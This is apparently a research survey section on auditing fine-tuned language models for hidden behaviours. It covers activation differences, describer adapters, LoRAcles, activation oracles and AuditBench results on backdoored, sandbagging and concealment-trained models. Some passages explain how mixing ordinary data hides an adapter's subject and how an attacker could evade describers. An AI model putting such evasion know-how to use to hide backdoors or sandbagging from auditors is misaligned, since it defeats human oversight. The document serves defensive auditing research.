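At rank 3, the investigator worked out roughly why the model behaved oddly, which would be more useful to an auditor than a few more items from the list of 52. But this was a brief experiment on one model, and nobody could have known beforehand which rank would work. An auditor could try several ranks and look for suspicions that recur, but this would also produce more false leads.

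The method may not work for full fine-tuning, which spreads the change over hundreds of directions. The experiments on intruder dimensions showed that even in LoRA adapters, the strongest directions sometimes contribute more to side effects than to the intended skill. If WeightWatch's twelfth direction was the main sign of the backdoor in its matrix, truncation to rank 1 would have discarded it.

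### Comparing activations on unrelated text

ΔW describes each matrix separately, while activations in a later layer reflect the combined effect of all the changes before it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of a model before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts the activations even when the text has nothing to do with that subject. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens:

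1. Take 10,000 ordinary texts, such as web pages, that have no connection with the fine-tuning.
2. Run both models on them and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position. This gives five vectors.
4. Turn each vector into words.
5. Add each vector, suitably scaled, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and read the answers.

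The fourth step uses two techniques. One multiplies the difference vector by the model's final weight matrix, which converts activations into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The other, called Patchscope, gave better results. It shows the model a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, and replaces the next word's activation with the difference vector. The model continues the pattern with the word the vector most resembles.

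The words for the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last was the cat model. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model.

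They then gave an investigator based on GPT-5 the words and the steered answers. The investigator could also send prompts to both models, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Investigator | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

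The differences were clearly more useful than ten times as many prompts. But a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it requires only recognising that the training was about baking. Higher grades require identifying particular claims, such as the wrong oven temperature. An adapter trained on an accurate cookbook would presumably produce the same kind of words, so an auditor who learns that an adapter concerns baking still has to find out whether its advice is correct.

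The method also worked when the investigator had only an ancestor of the starting model. Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. The difference then included all the chat training too, but the investigator did about as well on the ten models tested. This helps an auditor who can't get the exact starting model, which subtracting weights would require.

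### How ordinary training data weakens the trace

The strong traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can fit all of them a little better by always favouring that subject. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the difference vector with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data worse. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the shift was useful only for the training subject. The third, Gemma 3 1B, predicted web text slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

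Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed much of the trace. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 made a considerable difference, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the first 4,000, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned, so someone could hide the subject of an adapter with fairly little loss of what it had learned.

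Publishers may also do this unintentionally, since adding ordinary data is a common way to stop a model from forgetting its other skills. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models after broad chat training, and partial traces in models adapted to a broader field. The high scores therefore apply best to adapters trained on a single subject. If an attacker added a few poisoned examples to a large set of customer-service conversations, the average difference would probably point to customer service.

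These results support the suspicion that narrowly trained test models are unusually easy to audit. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers who build these models mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training set, while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

### Comparing features and neurons

An average activation difference combines everything that changed into one vector per position. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models with one list of features for both, can separate the changes. Each feature has one vector for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations from the same set of active features. If a feature's vector is close to zero for the base model but substantially longer for the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have added what the feature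 represents.

The auditor can then read the passages on which that feature is active. This gives a separate lead for each change, and a feature can appear even if it is active on too few tokens to affect the average. As with any SAE, training takes a lot of compute, and a trigger that never occurs in the training text gets no feature. Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that found methodological problems with crosscoders, corrected some of them, and then used the method to find informative differences between a base model and its chat version.

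An auditor can compare the model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. Each feed-forward neuron produces one number per token and adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by that number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They report that this helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They also argue that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which would explain how a small adapter can have a large effect.

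Comparing neurons may be especially useful when an edit leaves most of the model unchanged. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a backdoor needed changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons, and detecting it reliably required comparing the weights with the originals.

### Trying to switch a backdoor off

If an auditor could find a direction that controls a backdoor, it might be possible to disable the backdoor without finding the trigger. WeightWatch includes a simple version of this. When an activation *a* has an unusual similarity to a direction *u*, the tool can replace *a* with

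a − (a·u)u

which removes the part of *a* that lies along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. But the tool doesn't know which direction to remove until an input with the trigger arrives.

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these, and removing refusals already changes the weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be easy to overlook.

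Anthropic had earlier published a method that uses a few general questions to build a probe, a direction along which a model's activations differ when a backdoor is active. Harabor and colleagues first built a generic direction of this kind from six of these questions and pushed the models' activations along it, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without also breaking the models.

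The comparison with random directions matters because a strong enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model, and a badly disturbed model may fail at everything, including carrying out its backdoor. Without that control, some of the failures could have looked like repairs. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so an auditor who tries to repair a model this way should also read its written answers.

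A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but it is of little use to someone who has downloaded a suspect model, since anyone who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. The result is consistent with Zhong and Raghunathan's finding that generic contrasts, such as cheerful words and curses, don't cleanly identify triggered prompts. The failure doesn't show that the original probe is useless for detection, because a direction can detect a backdoor without controlling it.

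Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover an unknown trigger from a known action. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and not arbitrary strings. They trained a steering vector to make the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared this vector with the features of an SAE. If the nearest feature concerns future dates, for example, the auditor can try prompts that mention them. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Many different vectors may force the same action, and the one that training finds need not resemble the trigger.

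## Training a language model to describe a weight difference

The tools in the previous section leave an auditor with material to interpret, such as a list of words, a set of passages or the replies of a truncated model. Several groups have instead trained a language model to describe in a sentence or two what a fine-tune learned. Nobody knows how to write rules that turn ΔW into English, but researchers can easily make thousands of fine-tunes with behaviours they chose. They pair each fine-tune with a correct description and train a "describer" on the pairs. If the training examples are varied enough, the describer may also work on a fine-tune that nobody has described.

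### The training objective

Goel and colleagues call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. Their describer is a LoRA adapter, A, which the auditor adds to a fine-tuned model. The auditor then asks the combined model a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Training minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of fine-tunes, qᵢ is the question put to fine-tune i, and yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the correct answer. P is the probability that fine-tune i, with A added, gives to that token after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. In words, the training program adds the describer to each fine-tune, asks the question, and measures how unlikely the combined model finds the right answer. It then changes A, and only A, to make the right answers more likely.

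Suppose the answer is "Harry Potter" and each word is one token. If the combined model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, this example adds 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80 to the sum. If the first probability is 0.01 instead, the example adds 4.71. The same A has to work for every fine-tune, so to get a low loss it has to use something that differs from one fine-tune to the next, rather than store one answer.

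To make the training set, Goel and colleagues had a language model answer 270 questions for each topic in the manner of a fan of that topic. They then trained the 4,760 rank-1 adapters with "SEP codes" described in the first section on these answers. Each adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds to train on one graphics processor and cost 1.6 cents, so the whole set cost less than $80, not counting the cost of generating the text.

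### Results on hidden topics

Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 describer on 4,660 of the adapters and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored each guess against the true topic from 1 to 5, where 5 means practically the same topic. For the questioning methods in the table, another language model read the replies and guessed the topic. The results are for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Average score |
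|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 |
| Asking 20 everyday questions | 1.38 |
| Asking directly, with the trigger | 3.28 |
| Asking 20 everyday questions, with the trigger | 4.73 |
| Describer, without the trigger | 4.76 |

The describer did as well without the trigger as asking 20 questions did with it. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly without the trigger, even when it could send 100 messages to the base and fine-tuned models and compare the replies. But the describer needed a fairly large training set. Its score rose from 3.24 with 72 adapters to 4.73 with 1,165, and adding more after that made little difference.

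A describer trained only on rank-1 adapters did equally well on adapters of up to rank 64. On fully fine-tuned models, its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but only to 4.58 for Google's Gemma3-4B. It also worked when an unfamiliar kind of trigger, a zero-width space, replaced the code, scoring 4.66 with the space at the start of the message and 4.58 at a random position. So it had learned to do more than recognise adapters that respond to codes.

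In a second experiment, each adapter was trained on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline, and a new describer had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B, while having the fine-tuned model write a story and then summarising it scored 3.65. Some mistakes would mislead an auditor. For a headline about officials diverting money from library renovation to road repairs, the describer for Gemma3-4B produced one about officials delaying road repairs because the money had gone elsewhere, which has the right subject but reverses what happened.

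Neither describer was useful on the other's task. The topic describer scored 1.25 on the news adapters, and the news describer scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic adapters. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training sets. Real fine-tunes vary much more than these two collections, so a describer for auditing would need far more diverse training.

The same approach failed on triggers. Goel and colleagues trained describers on the same adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, and none got a single code right on 100 test adapters for any of five base models. Random guessing would get one code in a thousand right, an average of 0.5 in these 500 attempts, so the describers may have learned nothing about the codes. The hash-function analogy described earlier is one possible explanation.

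### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the training objective but switched to a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, used more varied fine-tunes, and added a training stage to discourage invented reports. They call the result an introspection adapter and consider the larger model the most important change.

Their fine-tunes belong to eight families:

| Family | Models | Example |
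|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Adds made-up times of day, but rarely |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest house |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
| Hidden among distractors | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence and has unrelated quirks |
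| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

The extra stage uses DPO to train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. Shenoy and colleagues set aside a tenth of the behaviours and trained the adapter on the rest. They had it describe the models with the reserved behaviours, and a judge graded each report from 1 to 10. An invented behaviour got 1 or 2, and a bland statement such as "I try to be helpful" got 3 or 4. Each training pair combined a report scoring at least 7 with one scoring at least two points lower. Some pairs also contrasted the true description with that of an unrelated behaviour. This stage improved the adapter's accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

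Shenoy and colleagues tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench with the benchmark's usual investigator. The investigator succeeded in 59% of attempts with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads or alters activations. When the researchers questioned the 56 models directly, the adapter gave at least one correct report on 50 of them. AuditBench's models have learned to deny their behaviours, but none of the models used to train the adapter had.

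### What the reports leave out

Several other tests used models with more complicated behaviours, and the adapter usually reported part of the truth. Without the adapter, the model with 52 reward-model biases, described in the previous section, reported only two of them. With it, the model reported 16 in response to 100 general questions, including one that training had not directly taught. That is a good result for an adapter trained to report one behaviour per model, but the responses never mentioned the underlying goal, which was to please reward models. SVD truncation had found fewer biases but had pointed the investigator towards reward models. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't show which method is better, but an auditor could learn something from each.

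The adapter also did fairly well on nine models trained on the kind of disguised data described in the first section. In each of five runs per model, a summarising program produced five guesses from the adapter's reports. At least one guess was correct in 57.8% of the runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run. The correct guesses were that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but they left out that the requests had to be disguised.

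In one of the correct runs, the right guess was ranked second. The top guess was that the model discouraged people from seeking emergency medical care, a claim the adapter often made up. An auditor who had only the list would have spent time checking the medical claim first.

Another test applied the adapter to two models from a sandbagging exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten other detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. Of the adapter's replies about these models, 33.0% described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. The details were mostly wrong, because the replies described password schemes like those in the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless 70-billion-parameter models for comparison, and they warn that the adapter might be reacting to an unrelated similarity in how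 the models were trained. The difference could justify a closer look at the two models, but it doesn't reliably show that they sandbag.

### Model size, variety and false positives

Larger models described themselves more accurately. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct answers about held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

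More variety in the training set helped too, but mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on one family of fine-tunes, 20.5% of its replies about held-out behaviours were correct, and with seven families 64.4% were. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one family to 10.0% with five and then stopped rising. These rates count single replies from a smaller model, so they are much lower than the investigator's 59%, which allows ten guesses after a long conversation. A developer worried about particular faults could therefore get good results by including similar faults in training, but someone auditing a stranger's adapter doesn't know which faults to include.

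The adapter has a high false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues report that it tends to describe some behaviours from the training set even when a model has none of them. The problem is especially bad on the base model, where many of the reported behaviours are made up. This is unsurprising because every model in the training set had something to report. An auditor who used the adapter on a harmless fine-tune would probably get a confident, specific description of a problem that doesn't exist.

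The choice of training families also affects what the adapter reports. On AuditBench models with harmful behaviours, adding the benign roles to the training set cut the average rate of correct reports from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many helpful models made the adapter less likely to report harm. Its reports therefore reflect what was common in its training as well as what is in the model. An auditor can roughly gauge this effect by applying the adapter to several harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, and can then ignore reports of harm that come up for all of them.

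Yes-or-no questions may be more reliable. An adapter also trained on them identified whether a model had a particular behaviour with over 90% accuracy. Auditors could use such questions to narrow down a list of suspicions, though they would have to think of the right behaviour first.

### When the describer memorises its training models

A describer can get a low training loss by memorising the description of each training model, without learning anything general. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that this happens quickly when they trained describers on 520 of the fine-tunes that Shenoy and colleagues had made for Qwen3-14B. After 300 steps, a describer had seen each model about 18 times and its training loss was below 0.01. Its AuditBench results peaked at about that point and then fell slightly.

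Their remedy is to make new training models by mixing old ones. Because all the fine-tunes come from the same base, a weighted average of two of them,

λ × (weights of the first) + (1 − λ) × (weights of the second)

usually shows some of each model's behaviour. If one model mentions tidal pools and the other recommends the cheapest house, the describer has to report both habits of the mixture. With a new random λ each time, the describer rarely sees the same weights twice, and nobody has to fine-tune another model.

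When three-quarters of the training examples were mixtures, the share of correct replies on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. Two simpler ways of varying the weights did less well in tests on ordinary language tasks, where adding random noise made little difference and rescaling each weight difference helped slightly. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining behaviours, and not just from more varied weights.

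The gain was smallest, at 0.36 points, for the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to deny it through KTO. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models differ too much from the training set. Mixing can only recombine behaviours already in that set. The researchers also expect difficulty with fine-tunes that used reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for auditors because developers now use reinforcement learning widely.

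### Giving the weights to the describer as input

The describers in *LoRAcles* receive the suspect model's weight difference and the auditor's question as input. They never run the suspect model, whereas an introspection adapter works by changing that model and running it.

The obstacle is that a language model takes tokens as input, and a weight difference is a set of large matrices. The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, gives the procedure:

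1. Compute ΔW for seven kinds of matrix in each of the 48 layers, apply SVD, and keep the 16 strongest directions of each.
2. If a matrix reads from the vector that passes between layers, use its input directions. If it writes to that vector, use its output directions. Either way, each direction is a list of 2,048 numbers, the same length as one of the model's activations.
3. Put one placeholder token in the describer's prompt for each direction. This makes 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 placeholders, in order of strength.
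4. Run the describer's first layers and add one direction *v* to the activation *h* at each placeholder:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖·v

   where ‖h‖ is the length of *h* and *v* has length one.
5. Let the describer continue and answer the question.

The later layers therefore receive the directions in the same form as activations from ordinary text. Scaling every *v* to length one discards the singular values, so the describer's input shows which directions are stronger but not by how much. The input also covers only one side of each matrix. For a matrix that writes to the shared vector, for example, it includes what the fine-tune added but not which input causes that addition.

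The describer is a copy of the base model with a large LoRA adapter. Its training is self-supervised, with correct answers drawn from existing text, so nobody has to invent thousands of behaviours. The developers train a LoRA adapter on a small set of documents like those used in pretraining, then train the describer to answer questions about the documents from the adapter's weights. For instance, if the documents give advice on living with asthma, the describer should identify that topic. *LoRAcles* reports that performance improved smoothly as the number of these training adapters grew to 100,000, for describers built on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B.

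### Is the describer reading its input?

A describer could produce a plausible answer while ignoring the weights. A simple test for this measured the describer's loss on the correct answer when it received the right directions, random directions, or another adapter's directions. The Qwen coding version passed on 181 adapters it had not trained on.

| Directions given to the describer | Loss per token |
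|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The gap between the first and last rows means that the describer typically gave each token of the correct answer about 2.4 times the probability when it had the right directions. Another adapter's directions gave worse results than random ones, as one would expect if the describer relies on the directions it is given. According to *LoRAcle*, the describer reliably identifies the subject and style of the training text but can attach the wrong name to the right event.

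*Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a model card from the Hugging Face account ceselder, which publishes development versions of the tool, describes an earlier version that failed the test. It was trained on adapters with ranks from 1 to 32. The gap between right and wrong adapters stayed at zero throughout training, and the describer didn't identify a single AuditBench behaviour. According to the card, this was because the scaling factor made directions from adapters of different ranks vary 32-fold in size. After a change to the scaling, the gap opened and the describer named the right behaviour at least once in six attempts for 48.2% of the models. Fluent answers alone don't show that a describer uses the weights, so anyone choosing one should ask for this test.

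### LoRAcles on AuditBench

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. It also reports that the describers can detect subliminal learning, where reading the training data does not reveal what the model learned, and can describe some behaviours of fully fine-tuned models.

In *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) reports that a development version from April 2026 on Qwen3-14B gave at least one correct answer in six attempts for 78.6% of the AuditBench models. Only 56.0% of all the answers were correct, so an auditor would often get both right and wrong descriptions of the same model. The 78.6% isn't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, which came from a different base model and an investigator with ten guesses. Both of ceselder's figures are probably somewhat inflated, because ceselder picked this version from a longer training run for its high scores on these tests.

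Scores also depend on how precisely the true behaviour is described to the grader. ceselder warns that replacing AuditBench's descriptions with looser ones inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. This effect is larger than the difference in scores between many competing tools.

When the repaired variable-rank version was given only the strongest direction per matrix, the describer found the behaviour of 8.9% of the models. It found 35.7% with 16 directions and 42.9% with 48, but only 32.1% with 64, perhaps because it was trained on at most 32. SVD truncation, by contrast, did well on many AuditBench models with a single direction. But that method involves running the truncated model and asking it questions, and the model can fill in a good deal from its own knowledge, whereas this describer has to work everything out from the directions it receives.

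*LoRAcles* warns that the describers are prone to hallucination and report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. If a company fine-tuned a model to draft contracts and an employee secretly added a small backdoor, the describer would probably describe the contract drafting accurately but not mention the backdoor.

### Some progress on triggers

*LoRAcles* describes its tool as the first with non-trivial success at putting semantic triggers into words. A semantic trigger has a meaning, such as a request to correct spelling. Diff Interpretation Tuning failed on codes made of arbitrary digits, so the new result, though useful, doesn't overturn the old one.

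The April version named the trigger at least once in four attempts for 12 of 20 backdoors, and 30% of its answers were correct. By the end of the same training run, the number had dropped to 7. More training data didn't reliably help either. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* reports that, in a series of smaller runs, going from 2,500 to 25,000 training adapters raised the success rate on AuditBench models from 14.3% to 30.4%. The number of triggers found fell from 8 in 20 to 3 in 20, though some of that drop is chance because there were so few backdoors.

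Even a tool that is right 30% of the time can help an auditor find triggers, because a suggested trigger is easy to test. If a describer suggests four candidates, the auditor can write a few prompts for each and compare the replies of the base and fine-tuned models. Without the candidates, the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

The input directions may explain some of the progress. A matrix that detects requests about spelling should have an input direction related to spelling, which the describer could recognise because the base model already represents that subject. Diff Interpretation Tuning did not give the describer these directions directly. But the two tools also differ in their training data and in the triggers they were tested on, and nobody has separated these causes.

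### Reading weights or reporting what the model represents

In Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters, the describer never receives the weights as data. It is added to the same model as the weight difference, and the order of addition makes no difference:

(M + ΔW) + A = (M + A) + ΔW

The left side can be read as a fine-tuned model with some help in reporting on itself, and the right side as an interpreter, M + A, that takes a weight difference as its input. Both describe the same computation, so we can't tell from the algebra which reading is closer to what happens inside the model. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their describer works mainly on weights or on activations.

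Experiments with very small describers indicate that most of the information was already in the model's activations, in a form that its later layers could turn into words. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers. So few numbers pass through such an adapter that it could not decode changes to hundreds of matrices. Even a fixed vector added at layer 20, which takes no information from the activations, raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

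The small adapter worked best in the middle layers, which fits this explanation. It worked less well in later layers, where few layers remained to act on the change. Shenoy and colleagues also traced the habit of adding a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. At each layer, they used the model's final matrix multiplication to turn activations into words. Without the describer, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers but faded before the end. With the describer, they lasted to the final layer and appeared in the answer. This is a single example, but it shows the kind of suppressed information that a small adjustment could bring out.

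Shenoy and colleagues also tested an introspection adapter on a model with no weight difference to describe. They made new fine-tunes of an AuditBench model, trained the adapter on those, and then questioned the original AuditBench model with the adapter attached. The model correctly reported two hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of replies, and in none without the adapter. The rates were 22% and 26% when the same behaviours came from fine-tuning done after the adapter was trained. The adapter therefore reports on the whole model to some extent, so an auditor can't assume that everything it describes came from the fine-tuning.

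The test with the wrong adapter's directions shows that a LoRAcle reads weights. But it reads them with the base model's own layers, as if they were activations, and it cannot interpret directions from a different base model. *Weight Oracles* does not use the base model. In its second experiment, the describer answers fixed questions about a tiny transformer's weights, such as whether some neurons never activate. The describer was trained only on networks with harmless abnormalities, but its answers could separate networks with a standard backdoor from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93. On a mixture of four kinds of attack, the AUROC was 0.81.

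These networks have only about 2,000 parameters each. At the threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the tool also flagged 20% of the clean networks. It detects a statistical sign of tampering but can't identify what the backdoor does. For models of realistic size, the describers that work well all depend on the base model to interpret the weights.

The difference matters if the behaviour needs a rare trigger. An introspection adapter can report a behaviour only if some trace of it appears while the model answers questions about itself. A LoRAcle examines the changed directions whether or not anything activates them, but it receives only 16, which may not include a weak one. An attacker would also need a different method for each tool, training the model to resist the adapter but disguising the weight difference from the LoRAcle. AuditBench's models were trained to resist ordinary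 questioning but not questioning with an adapter attached, so an auditor facing a prepared attacker may get worse results than those published.

### Are the reports introspection?

Researchers use "introspection" in more than one sense. Shenoy and colleagues discuss a strict sense, in which a model introspects if it has privileged access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. They don't claim that their adapters achieve this, and say that showing it would require further tests. Goel and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a model's ability to understand and describe parts of its own computation. They argue that any information the model has about a weight difference must be internal knowledge, since it has no other source.

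A correct report can still come from a superficial clue. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. If the training examples for "always recommends the cheapest house" kept mentioning the rule, a describer could pick up the repeated words without any access to how the model makes decisions. Shenoy and colleagues therefore removed explicit mentions of the rules from those examples, added examples with the wrong trigger to the backdoor data, and mixed ordinary conversations into several of the families. These precautions make simple word-matching less likely, but an unknown adapter from the internet comes without them, so a describer may report its most repeated subject instead of its behaviour.

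The question doesn't arise in the same way for the LoRAcles, because one model describes changes to another. In either case, the auditor can test the description by putting the fine-tuned model in the situation described and comparing its replies with the base model's.

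## Comparing the tools and deciding what an audit result supports

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on AuditBench by giving an investigator chat access to the target model plus one other tool at a time. A tool helped if the investigator found more hidden behaviours with it than with chat alone. The results favour tools that need no access to a model's internals, although they depend heavily on how the target model acquired its behaviour and learned to hide it.

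### Which tools helped the investigator

The success rates below are averages over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are the black-box ones from the first section that use raw text, user messages written by the target, and fixed openings for the target's replies. "Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes the inputs. The investigator can give the helper a hint, and it writes 20 or 100 different prompts and runs the target on all of them.

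Without the helper, prefilling did no better than chat and user sampling did only modestly better, so the number and variety of inputs matter a good deal. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a scaffolded version of ordinary questions, which would have shown how much the special formats add. The nearest equivalent was Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations based on 106 prepared scenarios. It did about as well as chat overall, but most of its scenarios concern sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involve.

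None of the white-box tools matched the scaffolded ones. The best white-box tool was the activation oracle, described below. SAEs helped the investigator find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. The logit lens, which applies the model's last multiplication to activations from an earlier layer, also had this mixed effect.

One model casts doubt on AI regulation when specific laws come up. On the version trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the investigator failed in all 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 3 of 16 attempts with SAE features, 14 with the activation oracle and all 16 with scaffolded user sampling. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to adjust their tools, so these figures may overstate how well the tools work.

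User sampling also revealed the trigger in the "contextual optimism" model. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on a document-trained version and in all 16 on a conversation-trained one, but none of the white-box tools helped.

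The easiest models to audit were document-trained with SFT concealment training, and the hardest were conversation-trained with KTO. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and tools that had helped on other models often lowered it. The white-box tools also did worse on models that had learned to conceal better, even though the concealment training consisted entirely of chat.

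### Why a working tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran it on fixed prompts and had another model judge whether the output contained useful evidence. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the investigator, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. It typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions, even when instructed to use it often. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

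The investigator also wasted effort on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often report faults they don't have. This probably explains why it did worse with steering than with chat alone. Petri's summaries led it to behaviours that develop over a long conversation, such as growing enthusiasm, but it then missed others that it would normally have found by chatting.

Sometimes the investigator had a good clue but didn't work out what it meant. For a model that writes code to pass only the given tests, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the actual behaviour. The judge in the separate test knew the true behaviour, which made the clue much easier to recognise.

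A developer can therefore show that a tool's output contains the answer without showing that an auditor would find it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that this gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, which could change how the tools rank.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives its input the same way a LoRAcle does, but the input is activations the auditor records while the target model runs on a prompt. The auditor can then ask the oracle a question such as "What is the secret word?"

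According to Anthropic's summary, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the oracles in *Activation Oracles* on a mixture of tasks. Some examples ask about a model whose system prompt gives it a role, such as a pirate. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words before or after the token that an activation came from. These examples need no human labels, so they are easy to produce in bulk.

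The oracles matched or beat the other methods on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, the auditor had to discover a secret word that the target model gives clues to but never outputs. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles only on activations from the original model, but the oracles also worked on its fine-tuned versions. An auditor could therefore train one oracle per base model and use it on many adapters.

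Later tests were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from them, although an auditor could have read those words directly. Anthropic also warns that an oracle may draw a conclusion the target never drew, such as combining several facts about a user and reporting that the target believes the user is Irish.

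In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task. The oracles were right in 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle for a numerical confidence rating gave no useful information. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Repeating the question 20 times was more informative, because 75% of the repeats agreed with the right answer and only 10% with the wrong one. Accuracy also rose, more than doubling in the best case, when the oracle scored each of the 20 possible words instead of answering freely. An auditor with a list of suspicions should therefore have the oracle score them all.

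*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, but the oracles still hallucinated frequently. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items had one. An auditor who filters answers this way can't treat the lack of a consistent answer as a sign that the model is clean.

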